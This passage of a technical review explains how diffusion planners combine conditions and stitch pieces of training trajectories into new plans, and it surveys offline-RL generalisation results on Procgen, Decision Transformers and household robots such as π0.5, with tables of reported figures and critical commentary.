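So the program should multiply the two conditional probabilities and divide by the unconditional one. For example, suppose there are four possible walks from the west room, and this time some recorded walks meet both conditions.

| Walk | Unconditional | Given "passes through north" | Given "ends in east" | Product ÷ unconditional | Rescaled to sum to 1 |
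|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| north room only | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| east room only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| north, then east | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| south, north, then east | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The two walks that meet both conditions keep their original ratio of two to one. Without the division, the ratio would be four to one, because the product includes each walk's frequency twice.

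A diffusion planner never computes these probabilities. However, its noise prediction is proportional to the negative gradient of the log-probability, and taking logarithms turns products into sums. The program can therefore add each condition's correction to the unconditional prediction:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + \omega \sum_{i} \big(\epsilon(y_i) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big)$$

To avoid a condition *y*₂ while meeting *y*₁, it subtracts the correction for *y*₂:

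$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + \omega\,\Big[\big(\epsilon(y_1) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big) - \big(\epsilon(y_2) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big)\Big]$$

Subtraction is a crude form of "not". Suppose the unwanted condition has a 50 per cent chance of holding on a risky trajectory and a 1 per cent chance on a safe one. True negation would favour the safe trajectory by about two to one, but subtraction with ω = 1 favours it by 50 to one. Ajay and colleagues demonstrated negation with the command "block A above block B, and not block B above block A". This is a weak test, because any tower that satisfies the first half also satisfies the second.

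### When no training example meets both conditions

If we delete the last two walks from the table, the product is zero for every walk that remains. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about images. The exact rule can pick out rare examples that meet both conditions, but it cannot produce anything that either condition's training examples exclude. A real network only approximates these probabilities, so a planner will still produce something, but the derivation no longer explains why the result should be right.

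Bradley and colleagues tested this with images that each showed a single object in a known place. They asked for several objects by adding the corrections for several places. This failed when they used the usual unconditional prediction as the baseline, and often produced no objects at all. When they used a model of empty scenes as the baseline, the method placed several objects correctly, although quality fell as the number of objects grew.

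A different baseline can help. Suppose a stray object appears in each spot of an "empty" scene with probability 0.01, independently of other spots. The probability of objects in both the left and right corners of the empty scene is then 0.0001. If the condition "object on the left" guarantees the left object and changes nothing else, the probability of both objects under that condition is 0.01. It is also 0.01 under the matching condition for the right. The rule gives 0.01 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0001 = 1, so the combined model is certain to show both objects.

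This works because each condition controls its own part of the image and leaves the rest looking like the background. Bradley and colleagues prove that the rule and ordinary diffusion sampling are both correct in this case. The same mathematics would apply to a plan if, for example, one condition affected only its beginning and another only its end, and the two parts were otherwise independent. That is a strong requirement, since the beginning of a route usually limits how it can end.

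### Why adding noisy corrections can miss the target

A second problem, even when suitable examples exist, is that the derivation holds for finished trajectories, but the planner applies the rule at every noise level. At each level, it should follow the noisy version of the combined distribution, but it has only the noisy versions of the separate distributions, and combining those generally gives a different result.

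Suppose noise replaces a walk half the time with one of the four walks chosen at random. If we combine the conditions correctly and then add the noise, the two suitable walks have a total probability of 75 per cent. If we add the noise to each column before combining, their total is only 65 per cent. The independence assumption fails because a noisy record leaves both conditions uncertain, and evidence about one is now also evidence about the other.

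In *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) blamed failed combinations on this sampling procedure, not the trained model. They proposed samplers based on Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws from a distribution by taking many small random steps. They also had the network represent an energy, a number that is lower for more likely outputs, so that the sampler could reject bad steps.

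Better sampling doesn't always solve the problem. Bradley and colleagues found that yellow objects combined well with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with red, green, brown or grey ones, and more sophisticated samplers didn't fix the combinations that failed. They also prove that a combined distribution can change abruptly as the noise decreases, even when each separate distribution changes smoothly. A sampler that lowers the noise gradually may then fail to follow the change.

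### Decision Diffuser's combined constraints and gaits

In the simplest test by Ajay and colleagues, a simulated robot moved on a plane. Each of the 1,000 training trajectories was labelled as ending either inside a circle of radius 1 or outside a smaller circle of radius 0.7 with the same centre. Given one label, the planner always produced trajectories that satisfied it. When it combined both labels, 91.3 per cent of its trajectories ended in the ring between the circles.

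But a trajectory that ends in the ring meets both conditions whichever label it has, so the training data probably contained many such trajectories. The ring also covers 51 per cent of the larger circle, so a planner that used only the "inside" label would succeed about half the time if its trajectories' endings were spread evenly over that circle.

The next test used a simulated robot arm and four blocks. Each of the 10,000 demonstrations had a label such as "block A is higher than block B", and the new commands required A to be above B and B above C.

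| Task | One condition | Combined conditions |
|---|---|---|
| build one tower | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| rearrange the blocks, possibly into two towers | 62.7% | 67.2% |

In the experiments by Ajay and colleagues, combining conditions didn't reduce success, which is suspicious if the combinations were really new. The researchers write that they provided no demonstrations for the combined conditions, but they also describe the demonstrations as towers of all four blocks. One in six randomly ordered towers has A above B above C, so perhaps only the labels had never been combined. The rearrangement task is more informative, because blocks arranged in two towers differ from the single towers in the demonstrations.

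Combining gaits required behaviour that was more clearly missing from the data. A simulated four-legged robot learned bounding, pacing and trotting from 2,500 demonstrations of each, none of which mixed gaits. When the program combined the corrections for bounding and pacing, the robot switched between the two. A separate network classified 60.1 per cent of moments as bounding, 38.5 per cent as pacing and 1.4 per cent as trotting.

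The exact rule can't explain this, since it gives zero probability to any trajectory that contains both gaits. A plausible explanation is that the planner mainly makes neighbouring moments consistent, so one gait can appear in one stretch of the plan and the other gait elsewhere. The result shows that the planner wasn't replaying a whole training trajectory. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the running, because the classifier had to choose one of three gaits even for a clumsy movement between them.

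Ajay and colleagues also tried adding the labels for bounding and pacing together and giving the network the sum. The network failed to produce any gait, because it had never received such a label in training. In the method that worked, it made a separate prediction for each familiar label and a formula written by people combined the two, so the network itself hadn't learned to follow a new command. As with the coached π0.7 robot, much of the recombining happened outside the trained policy.

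### More obstacles than in training

This method is particularly well suited to moving around obstacles. *Potential Based Diffusion Motion Planning* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024) builds on an older robotics technique that uses a *potential*, which assigns low values near the goal and high values near obstacles. The robot moves toward lower values, and engineers can add an obstacle by adding its potential, but the robot may get stuck at a low point that isn't the goal. Luo and colleagues used diffusion to learn a potential for whole trajectories, which helps a plan escape these low points while it is still noisy.

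In the simplest environment, a point crossed a square containing six square obstacles. The network trained on 3,000 layouts and was tested on 100 new ones, with 20 pairs of start and goal in each. For layouts with more obstacles, the program divided the obstacles into groups small enough for the network, computed a potential for each group and added the potentials together.

| Obstacles | Same network, all obstacles at once | Same network, potentials added | Network trained on larger numbers too |
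|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 9 | 95.4% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 98.8% | 99.9% |

The middle columns use the same trained network, so the difference between them comes from the combination rule. Adding potentials helped more with a pair of robot arms trained with five obstacles and tested with nine, where it gave 87.8 per cent success, compared with 58.1 per cent for processing all the obstacles at once. The method also combined two models trained separately, one on six small obstacles and the other on three large ones, and solved 98.9 per cent of problems that contained all nine.

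These figures measure the whole planning system, which generates 20 candidate trajectories and uses a collision checker to find one that works. If each candidate had an independent one-in-five chance of avoiding every obstacle, at least one of the 20 would succeed 98.8 per cent of the time. The number of collision checks per problem rose from 97 with six obstacles to 308 with ten, which suggests the planner was rejecting more candidates. The network that received all the obstacles at once was also tested with 20 candidates and a collision checker, so these do not explain the advantage of adding potentials.

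Obstacles are also easy conditions to combine. A path that avoids ten obstacles avoids any six of them, so it can be likely under every group's potential. Luo and colleagues show that adding potentials is exact if all valid paths are equally likely. Their training paths came from a search program that favours short routes, so this assumption held only approximately, but the method still worked well.

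The successes are evidence that the planner is not replaying whole trajectories learned for familiar layouts, because the obstacles were in new places and a blocked route requires a different path. They are weaker evidence that the network itself pursues new combinations of goals, since the program has to identify the separate conditions, choose the groups and check the result.

### Instructions that name several tasks

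Some commands contain several conditions that apply one after another. *SkillDiffuser* (Liang, Mu and colleagues, 2023) handles these on a simulated robot arm by planning with one skill at a time. One network uses the camera image and the instruction to choose from 20 learned skills. A diffusion model plans with the chosen skill for a few steps, and then the network chooses again. The method never adds the corrections for two skills together, so it tests sequencing and not the combination rule.

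Liang and colleagues tested SkillDiffuser on 12 new instructions, such as "open drawer and move black mug right". It succeeded 25.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent for the best alternative and 13.3 per cent for a Decision Transformer that took instructions but had no separate skills. SkillDiffuser averaged only 43 per cent on six single tasks. At that rate, it would complete two unrelated tasks about 18 per cent of the time, so low scores on the longer instructions don't by themselves show that it has trouble combining tasks.

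The 12 instructions also mix two kinds of novelty. Ten combine two or three tasks, while the other two each require one movement with a new pairing of colour and direction, such as moving the white mug right. An average over all 12 can't show which kind the planner handles better.

### When conditions conflict

A user can also combine conditions that no trajectory could meet, such as A above B and B above A. The exact rule gives every trajectory zero probability, which would warn the user, but the sampler never computes that probability. It keeps adding corrections and returns a plan anyway. Ajay and colleagues report that Decision Diffuser behaves incoherently in this case. If the plan contains pairs of consecutive states unlike any in the data, the network that turns states into actions can make further errors.

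Conditions can also interfere with each other without being logically contradictory. Bradley and colleagues successfully combined "photo of a dog" with "photo, with red hat", but combining "photo of a dog" with "photo of a horse" gave a strange result, even though a photo can contain both animals. The dog and horse descriptions both determine the main subject, while adding a hat doesn't change it. Bounding and pacing interfere in a similar way, since both determine how the legs move at every moment, and the robot alternated between them without any instruction about when to switch.

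A separate check can catch some of these failures. In the obstacle tests, the collision checker could reject every candidate and make the planner try again. Such checks are easy when a program can test each condition, as it can for collisions or the order of blocks. They are harder when a condition exists only as a label on demonstrations, because the planner's own predictions are then the main evidence of what the condition requires.

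## When do diffusion planners join pieces of training trajectories into new plans?

Combining conditions is only useful if the planner can generate plans that its training data don't contain. *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023) argues that Diffuser, the planner from Janner and colleagues, can join familiar pieces of trajectories in new ways by making many local adjustments. But Clark and Shkurti (2025), in *What Do You Need for Diverse Trajectory Composition in Diffusion Planning?*, found that the standard networks mostly repeat whole training trajectories when data are scarce.

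### Counting new plans

Clark and Shkurti describe each trajectory as a set of elements, such as the junctions on a route. They call a plan *memorised* if all its elements occur together in one training trajectory, and *novel* otherwise.

Suppose the training data contain two routes through numbered junctions, {1, 2, 5} and {3, 2, 6}. The plan {1, 2, 6} is novel because neither route contains both 1 and 6. It follows the first route to junction 2 and then the second to junction 6. A plan that stops after {1, 2} is memorised but incomplete, so completion is measured separately.

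In the main maze, every training route runs from the top left corner to the bottom right, with a random choice between right and down at each junction. About 705,000 such routes exist, and the training set contained 316 trajectories. Each network generated 1,000 whole routes without replanning.

| Network | Completed the maze | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, the convolutional network in Diffuser | 100% | 0% |
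| diffusion transformer | 99% | 2% |
| Eq-Net, designed by Clark and Shkurti | 99% | 80% |

The U-Net succeeded every time and did so entirely by replay. A success rate alone would have ranked it first.

Novelty is a fairly easy test to pass, since a plan that differs from a training route at a single junction counts as novel. Eq-Net still memorises training routes, since it repeated one about 20 per cent of the time, whereas a program that chose at random at each junction would do so less than 1 per cent of the time.

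Eq-Net also produced more novel plans than the other two networks in tasks with robot arms. In one task, 50 recordings showed an arm moving three blocks from one nine-cell plate to another, which can empty and fill 7,056 different combinations of cells.

### Two properties that help a planner recombine

Clark and Shkurti attribute the difference to two properties that other researchers had used to explain how image diffusion models produce new images. A network has a *local receptive field* if, at each denoising step, it adjusts each moment of the plan using only the moments near it. It is *shift equivariant* if it treats a stretch of the plan the same way wherever that stretch occurs. In symbols,

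$$M(\tau)_s = M(\tau_{\Omega(s)})_s \qquad \text{and} \qquad M(U\tau) = U\,M(\tau)$$

where *M* is the network's denoising output, τ is the noisy plan, *s* is one moment in it, Ω(*s*) is the neighbourhood of that moment and *U* slides the plan earlier or later.

The building example shows why both matter. A network that processes the whole plan at once can learn that walks from the west room into the hall end in the north room. A local network predicts what follows the hall without the west room as an input, so the east room remains possible. Position in the plan can also reveal which recorded walk the plan is following. If one walk reached the hall at step 2 and another at step 5, a network that uses step numbers could distinguish them and reproduce the rest of the matching walk.

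A local network can still produce a plan that connects a distant start and goal. If the plan has six moments and each denoising step updates a moment using only its immediate neighbours, information about the first moment reaches the last after five steps.

The U-Net lacks both properties, even though it applies the same small filters along the whole sequence, because it also shrinks the sequence between layers. This spreads information across the whole plan and makes the output depend on absolute position. Clark and Shkurti confirmed the dependence on position by sliding a patch of noise 40 positions along an otherwise empty plan, which changed the U-Net's output for that patch. Eq-Net leaves out the shrinking and uses mostly small filters.

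The filters can also be too small. With the largest filters tested, 51 per cent of Eq-Net's plans were novel and 99 per cent completed the maze. With the smallest, 97 per cent were novel, but the share that completed the maze fell slightly, to 97 per cent.

To separate locality from shift equivariance, they built a local network that also received step numbers, and trained a U-Net on shifted data to make it approximately shift equivariant. To shift a trajectory, they deleted everything before a random moment and repeated the final state to fill the end. Unlike the augmentation of Ghugare and colleagues, this does not join trajectory pieces in new ways.

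They tested these networks in a smaller maze, with about 200 recorded walks between points on its edge. Each test used a start and a goal that never appeared in the same recording.

| Network | Local | Shift equivariant | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | no | no | 0% |
| U-Net with shifted data | no | approximately | 0.4% |
| Eq-Net with step numbers | yes | no | 13% |
| Eq-Net | yes | yes | 84% |

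Clark and Shkurti conclude that a planner needs both locality and equivariance, and that locality matters more. The evidence that locality matters more is weaker than the evidence that both are needed, because shifted data only encourage equivariance, while removing the shrinking layers guarantees it.

Plain imitation failed on the same kind of new start-goal pairs in Ghugare and colleagues' mazes. Eq-Net succeeded on most of the new pairs here, although it was trained only by imitation, without value estimates or added goals. On a real robot arm with three training trajectories and one possible way to combine them, it succeeded 77 per cent of the time, while the U-Net and the transformer never succeeded.

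### Replanning, more data and altered data

A planner can also get these properties from how people train or run it. In *replanning*, for example, it makes a short plan, carries it out and plans again with little memory of what came before. Each plan covers only nearby moments, and training on short pieces from anywhere in a trajectory makes plans depend less on absolute position within it. On two block-moving tasks, a diffusion policy with frequent replanning produced novel plans about as well as Eq-Net. Each short movement can replay one from training, as in the cup experiment of He and colleagues, even when the whole route is new.

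More training data also helps. In the main maze, Eq-Net began to produce new routes at about 56 training trajectories, the transformer at about 560 and the U-Net at about 5,600. Clark and Shkurti found that the standard networks became more local as the training set grew, meaning that each moment's update depended less on distant moments.

This probably explains why earlier planners seemed to recombine so well. Many of them learned from thousands of trajectories, some replanned every few steps, and the D4RL mazes often didn't require joining at all. Diffusion models aren't guaranteed to learn to be local, though. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* found that, in some settings but not others, image models could generate more objects than any training image contained.

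Another option is for a program to join the pieces before training, as in the augmentation of Ghugare and colleagues. *State-covering trajectory stitching* (Lee and Choi, 2025) cuts recordings into segments and progressively builds new training trajectories from them. Sun, Mishra and colleagues (2026) note in *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* that such methods often need a task-specific description of the state, which makes them harder to transfer to tasks with complex dynamics.

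Locality also has a drawback, because some tasks depend on much earlier events. Clark and Shkurti describe an experiment in which a robot had to move a piece of fruit to another slot while a person disturbed it. A model with a short history recovered from the disturbance but forgot which fruit to move. With the full history, it repeated its training recordings, none of which showed a recovery. Adding predictions from histories of different lengths solved both problems.

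### When distant conditions block a join

How the planner receives its start and goal also affects whether it can join trajectories. In *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models*, O'Mahoney, Yu and Havoutis (2025) trained planners for a robot arm on movements that formed a cross. Every recorded movement ran between opposite ends of the cross, and the tests used pairs of ends that never appeared together in training.

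They compared two ways of supplying a plan's endpoints. Direct conditioning gives the network the start and goal at every moment of the plan. With inpainting, information about the start and goal reaches each moment in between only through its neighbours. They measured the squared error between the plan's actual and required endpoints.

| Network | Inpainting | Direct conditioning |
|---|---|---|
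| U-Net | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| transformer | 0.30 | 1.73 |

Direct conditioning gave far larger errors with both networks. O'Mahoney and colleagues explain that when both endpoints can influence every moment of the plan during training, the network learns to reproduce the whole recording that goes with them. An unfamiliar pair of endpoints then matches no recording. The error is measured only at the ends of the plan, so a low error doesn't rule out an impossible jump in the middle.

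The recorded actions also had to contain a little random noise. Without it, the U-Net's error rose from 0.16 to 0.81. When every joint received the same random value, the error was 1.62. O'Mahoney and colleagues suggest that independent noise for each joint breaks up fixed patterns of joint positions, which would otherwise reveal which recording a movement came from.

O'Mahoney and colleagues treat the U-Net as local, while Clark and Shkurti found that it isn't. The amount of training data may explain the difference. O'Mahoney and colleagues collected their data from 10,000 parallel simulations, and the U-Net in the maze became more local as its training set grew.

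### Building a long plan from overlapping chunks

CompDiffuser, the planner that solved every point maze from Ghugare and colleagues, makes locality part of the planning procedure. Luo and colleagues divide a long plan into *K* overlapping chunks and assume that each chunk depends directly only on its neighbours:

$$p(\tau \mid \text{start}, \text{goal}) \propto p(\tau_1 \mid \text{start}, \tau_2)\; p(\tau_K \mid \tau_{K-1}, \text{goal}) \prod_{k=2}^{K-1} p(\tau_k \mid \tau_{k-1}, \tau_{k+1})$$

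No term contains both the start and the goal, so the model doesn't penalise a pair that never occurred together in training, as long as chunks like those in the training data can connect them.

One network learns all these terms. During training, a program cuts a recorded trajectory into overlapping chunks and adds the same level of noise to each. The network then predicts the noise in one chunk, given the parts of the neighbouring chunks that overlap with it. For chunks at either end of the plan, the real start or goal replaces the missing neighbour. To make a plan, the program:

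1. fills all *K* chunks with random noise
2. removes a little noise from the first chunk, given the start and the overlap with the second
3. does the same for each later chunk, using the updated chunk before it and the old version of the chunk after it
4. updates the last chunk, given the goal
5. repeats the whole pass until no noise remains, then blends the overlaps

Information about the start can reach every chunk in a single pass, while information about the goal moves back one chunk per pass. Because there are many passes, the middle of the plan can adapt to both. Running the passes from goal to start worked equally well in the point mazes. Updating all the chunks at once, which moves information more slowly, lowered success in the giant ant maze from 65 to 48 per cent.

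Luo and colleagues tested Decision Diffuser, which generates the whole trajectory as one piece, in the three point mazes that CompDiffuser solved. Decision Diffuser succeeded 0, 30 and 0 per cent of the time. The mazes required longer plans as well as new start-goal pairs, so the failures don't come from the new pairs alone.

The OGBench ant mazes allow a comparison with HIQL, the strongest value-learning method on those mazes. Luo and colleagues also varied how much of the ant's state the planner generated. The simplest version plans only the ant's position on the floor, and a separate network produces the leg movements.

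| Method | Medium | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL | 94% | 67% | 21% |
| CompDiffuser, 2 position variables | 96% | 86% | 65% |
| CompDiffuser, 15 variables, with joint positions | 95% | 66% | 41% |
| CompDiffuser, 29 variables, with joint velocities | 97% | 66% | 28% |

In the giant maze, joining chunks succeeded 65 per cent of the time and value learning 21 per cent, so joining chunks can work over distances where value learning mostly fails. But this lead depends heavily on planning only the ant's position. When the plan covers 29 variables, the lead shrinks to seven points in the giant maze and disappears in the large one. Replanning also matters, since the ant reached the goal in the giant maze only 27 per cent of the time when it had to follow its first plan to the end.

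### Chunks that pull in different directions

A diffusion planner is supposed to follow the gradient of the log-probability of the whole plan. Sun and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, CompDiffuser's joined updates are not the gradient of any log-probability over whole plans.

If a diffusion planner's denoising updates follow the gradient of a single function over whole plans, the states in a plan must influence each other equally. When a small change in state *b* alters the update to state *a*, an equal change in *a* must alter the update to *b* by the same amount. CompDiffuser doesn't meet this condition, because the inside of a chunk responds to the boundary supplied by its neighbour, but the boundary doesn't respond in return.

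They illustrate the consequence with plans that must start and end at 0 and stay near either +1 or −1 in between. Each chunk covers only three values, so either side is plausible within a chunk. CompDiffuser did well on 4-step plans, but its 12-step plans often jumped from one side to the other.

Their correction measures the disagreement across the whole plan with a single number, an energy. Leaving out the weights for overlapping states, it is

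$$E = \sum_k \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\big\|x_k - \mu_k(b_k)\big\|^2$$

where $x_k$ is the current content of chunk *k*, $b_k$ is its boundary, $\mu_k$ is the network's prediction for the chunk given that boundary, and σ is the noise level. Suppose the inside of a chunk is a single state at −1, the boundary is at +1, the network predicts that the inside should equal the boundary, and σ is 1. Reducing the energy pushes the inside up with a force of 2 and the boundary down with a force of 2. CompDiffuser's rule includes only the push on the inside. Sun and colleagues call the missing push the *boundary reaction*.

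Computing this push exactly requires differentiating through the network at every step. They approximated it by assuming that each state depends mainly on the states just before and after it, and got nearly the same success rates. They then compared the two joining rules using the same trained networks.

| Ant maze | Variables planned | CompDiffuser | With the energy correction |
|---|---|---|---|
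| large | 2 | 74% | 82% |
| large | 15 | 83% | 89% |
| giant | 2 | 72% | 82% |
| giant | 15 | 41% | 51% |

The correction helped in all four cases, but each figure comes from only three runs, and the ten-point gain with two variables in the giant maze is within the spread of those runs. More computation can also reduce inconsistency. CDGS, which repeatedly resamples the plan, matched the 82 per cent in the giant maze but took 168 seconds per episode instead of 25.

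These results also only partly match the decline that Luo and colleagues found when they added variables. In the large maze, CompDiffuser did better with 15 variables than with two. Sun and colleagues used a transformer for the 15-variable plans and a U-Net for the two-variable ones, so the choice of network may matter as much as the number of variables. In the giant maze, adding variables still lowered success sharply.

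The theory doesn't guarantee a good plan. Sun and colleagues add their correction to CompDiffuser's own updates, so the complete procedure still doesn't exactly follow the gradient of a single energy function. Low energy also means only that the chunks agree with one another. A low-energy plan can still be useless if all its chunks lead through a door that someone has since locked.

### Systematic recombination, with help from the designer

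When these planners succeed on new pairs, they are clearly not replaying whole trajectories. They can also join walking to other behaviour. In one OGBench task, an ant must walk to a ball and push it to a goal, but each recording shows only walking or only dribbling. In Sun and colleagues' tests, CompDiffuser succeeded 61 per cent of the time in an open arena, compared with 23 per cent for HIQL, and 17 per cent of the time in a medium maze, compared with 8 per cent for HIQL.

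This behaviour is best described as systematic recombination. The commanded goal changes which pieces the planner uses and how it connects them, but the pieces come from the training trajectories. CompDiffuser receives the start, the goal and the neighbouring chunks, but no description of the maze. If someone blocked a corridor after training, these inputs would not show the change, and replanning from the same spot could produce the same blocked route.

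A planner can respond to a new obstacle if a program supplies the missing information. O'Mahoney and colleagues placed a sphere in the path of an arm whose recorded movements were almost straight. Their planner routed the arm around spheres up to four times as large as those earlier methods could avoid. The sphere was a counterfactual change because the straight movement would have hit it. But a hand-written formula measured the distance to the sphere and pushed the plan away from it, so the trained network didn't have to infer that the obstacle mattered.

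Designers also simplify the search for a route. For the ant mazes, Sun and colleagues set the number of chunks in advance to three, six or nine, depending on the size of the maze, which gives the planner a rough length for the first plan. The exact number isn't critical. In the giant point maze, Luo and colleagues got between 50 and 56 per cent success without replanning when they used anything from 7 to 12 chunks. With too many chunks, however, the route doubled back to use up the extra length. Luo and colleagues leave choosing the number automatically to future work.

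## What happens when the environment is new?

The stitching tests changed the trip but kept the maze. When the environment itself changes, a policy can fail even on a trip it has practised. In the six-room building, the change could be one of four kinds:

- *Appearance*: someone repaints the walls.
- *Layout*: someone locks a door or moves a room.
- *Dynamics*: the doors become heavy, and one push no longer gets the walker through. The map is the same, but actions have different effects.
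- *Task domain*: the job is now a different one in a different place, such as steering a boat.

Researchers often describe a family of related environments with a hidden variable *c*, called the context:

$$M(c) = (S, A, T_c, R_c, \rho_c)$$

All the environments share the same states *S* and actions *A*. The context *c* determines what each action leads to (*T*), the reward (*R*) and the distribution of starting states (*ρ*). Training and testing use different contexts. The policy never receives *c*, so it can adapt only to what it can observe.

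### New levels of a familiar game

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You et al., 2024) compared policies trained on recordings from Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose program-generated levels differ in appearance, layout and dynamics. For each game, every method learned from a million steps of play by expert agents on 200 levels, then played 100 new levels.

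Averaged over the games, plain behavioural cloning did best on both familiar and new levels. The Decision Transformer, which was given a target score as its command, did almost as well as cloning on familiar levels but much worse on new ones.

To interpret these scores, we need to know what random play would earn. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured random scores for eight of the games. The table combines those baselines with Mediratta and colleagues' results for four games.

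| Game | Random play, new levels | Cloning, familiar levels | Cloning, new levels | Decision Transformer, familiar levels | Decision Transformer, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 9.48 | 8.26 | 9.42 | 8.08 |
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 20.91 | 17.69 | 14.39 | 10.72 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 12.36 | 7.85 | 11.42 | 1.47 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 7.78 | 2.42 | 7.32 | 1.78 |

The random scores come from a different evaluation program, so small differences from them mean little. But the Decision Transformer seems to have lost nearly all its skill on new Miner levels, while cloning kept most of its skill. On new Heist levels, neither policy beat random play. Ordinary reinforcement learning can fail in the same way. When Keshari used it to train agents on Heist, longer training raised their score on familiar levels to 6.94 without improving it on new ones.

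The score command doesn't explain the collapse in Miner, because a transformer without it scored 1.53. Both transformers also received a history of recent steps. They may have used it to recognise a level and replay the moves recorded for it, but the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish this from simple confusion.

A low score can also depend on how the agent picks actions. In Keshari's tests on new Miner levels, the trained agents averaged 5.93 when they sampled actions from their probabilities, but only 0.60, about half the score of random play, when they always took the most probable action. A plausible reason is that an agent with no randomness can repeat the same failing move until time runs out.

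The variety of levels mattered more than the amount of data. When Mediratta and colleagues spread a million steps over as many as 100,000 levels, every method improved on new levels. Collecting ten times as many steps from the original 200 levels barely helped. We would expect this if policies trained on few levels rely on details of those levels.

Value learning beat cloning on new levels of some games, including Starpilot, but did badly in Miner and Heist. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) suggest one reason. Many such methods are pessimistic about actions that are rare in the data, and the data may cover some environments better than others. For a simplified setting where the test environments are, for example, rotated versions of the training ones, they prove that even extreme pessimism can be harmless if it is the same in every version, while mild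 pessimism that differs between versions can ruin the policy. In a simulated reaching task, the best remedy was to train the policy directly to act consistently across rotated scenes, which worked better than adding rotated recordings to the data.

Mediratta and colleagues also tested new instructions on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the policy has to find and buy a described product. Here the context changes the reward, because each instruction makes a different product correct. After training on human demonstrations for 398 instructions, cloning got the highest average score on 500 new ones, not far below its score on familiar ones. Longer training raised scores on familiar instructions and lowered them on new ones. The team didn't test the Decision Transformer because the web pages were too long for its input.

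### New dynamics

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Transformer as a Foundation Model for Partially Observable Continuous Control*, changed the dynamics more directly. They trained Decision Transformers, starting from the language model GPT-2, to control five simulated systems, including a helicopter, an aircraft and a fluid-like system governed by Burgers' equation. For each system, they trained on 30 versions with different physical properties and tested on nine whose properties fell outside the training range.

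The policy trained on Burgers' equation was then applied to a different equation, which describes a substance that spreads, drifts and reacts. In the table, 0 is the score of a partly trained controller and 1 is the score of the fully trained controller that produced the data.

| Change | No demonstrations | Ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| same system, properties outside the trained range | 0.60 to 1.27 | 1.01 to 1.46 |
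| new equation, ordinary properties | −1.00 | 1.01 |
| new equation, more extreme properties | −0.72 | 1.01 |

The policies still worked when the system's properties changed, but they failed on the new equation until they had adapted to ten demonstrations. The abstract's claim of generalisation to "completely new tasks" therefore applies to new versions of a system the policy already controlled.

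The new equation also came with a new target, a different pattern toward which the controller had to steer the system. The policy's command was a total reward, which doesn't describe the pattern. The policy may have lost its ability to control the system, or it may have steered competently toward the old target. The ten demonstrations contained information about both the new dynamics and the new target, so the recovery doesn't show which information the policy had lacked.

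### Games and tasks missing from training

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) trained one model on recordings of 41 Atari games and held out five others. At each step, the model predicted which scores were plausible, favoured the high ones and chose an action to match, so a user didn't need to choose a score.

Lee and colleagues first trained the model further on 1 per cent of each held-out game's recordings. It then outperformed the alternatives, including value learning from scratch on the same small dataset. This shows that experience with other games makes a new game quicker to learn. They left open whether the policy could play a new game without this further training.

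A later model, DT-Mem, adds a memory module to the Decision Transformer. *Think Before You Act* (Kang, Laroche and colleagues, 2024) tested it on Meta-World, the set of simulated manipulation tasks, with 45 tasks for training and five for testing. DT-Mem scored 0.92 on the training tasks and 0.20 on the new ones, rising to 0.95 after further training on the new tasks. An earlier model, Hyper-Decision Transformer, went from 0.12 to 0.92 on the new tasks. The scores after further training, taken alone, would make both models seem to generalise almost perfectly. The held-out Atari results are harder to use because Kang and colleagues describe them both as a test without further training and as "fine-tuning results".

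More recent agents play unfamiliar games without further training. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that follows verbal instructions in video games. The agent completed some non-trivial tasks in Minecraft and the survival game ASKA, neither of which it was trained on, while its predecessor struggled. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports good results in unseen browser games, the shooter Doom and simulated 3D environments. Its browser-game scores are the best of at least five runs, which would overstate the usual performance of an agent that succeeds only occasionally.

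Both agents build on models pretrained on text and images. There is a lot about Minecraft and Doom online, so pretraining may have included information about these games even if gameplay training did not.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The best-known test of robots in new homes used π0.5, a vision-language-action model and a predecessor of π0.7. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes, but 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including other robots and the web. Given a command such as "place the dishes in the sink", the model first writes a smaller step, such as "pick up the cup", and then produces the movement.

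Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in the kitchens and bedrooms of three homes that were not in the training data. The tasks were to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. They ran each task ten times in each home, and the score was roughly the percentage of steps completed. They report consistent success on a variety of tasks, many of which took two to five minutes.

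A controlled experiment in mock rooms is more informative about why it worked. The experiment varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of distinct training examples the same. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations, as did the rate at which the robot picked up the object named in the command. The model trained on 104 locations outside the test rooms did about as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test rooms, which suggests that few of its remaining failures were due to the rooms being new.

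Performance was much worse without the data from other sources, even for a model trained in the test rooms, so the variety of homes alone doesn't explain the result.

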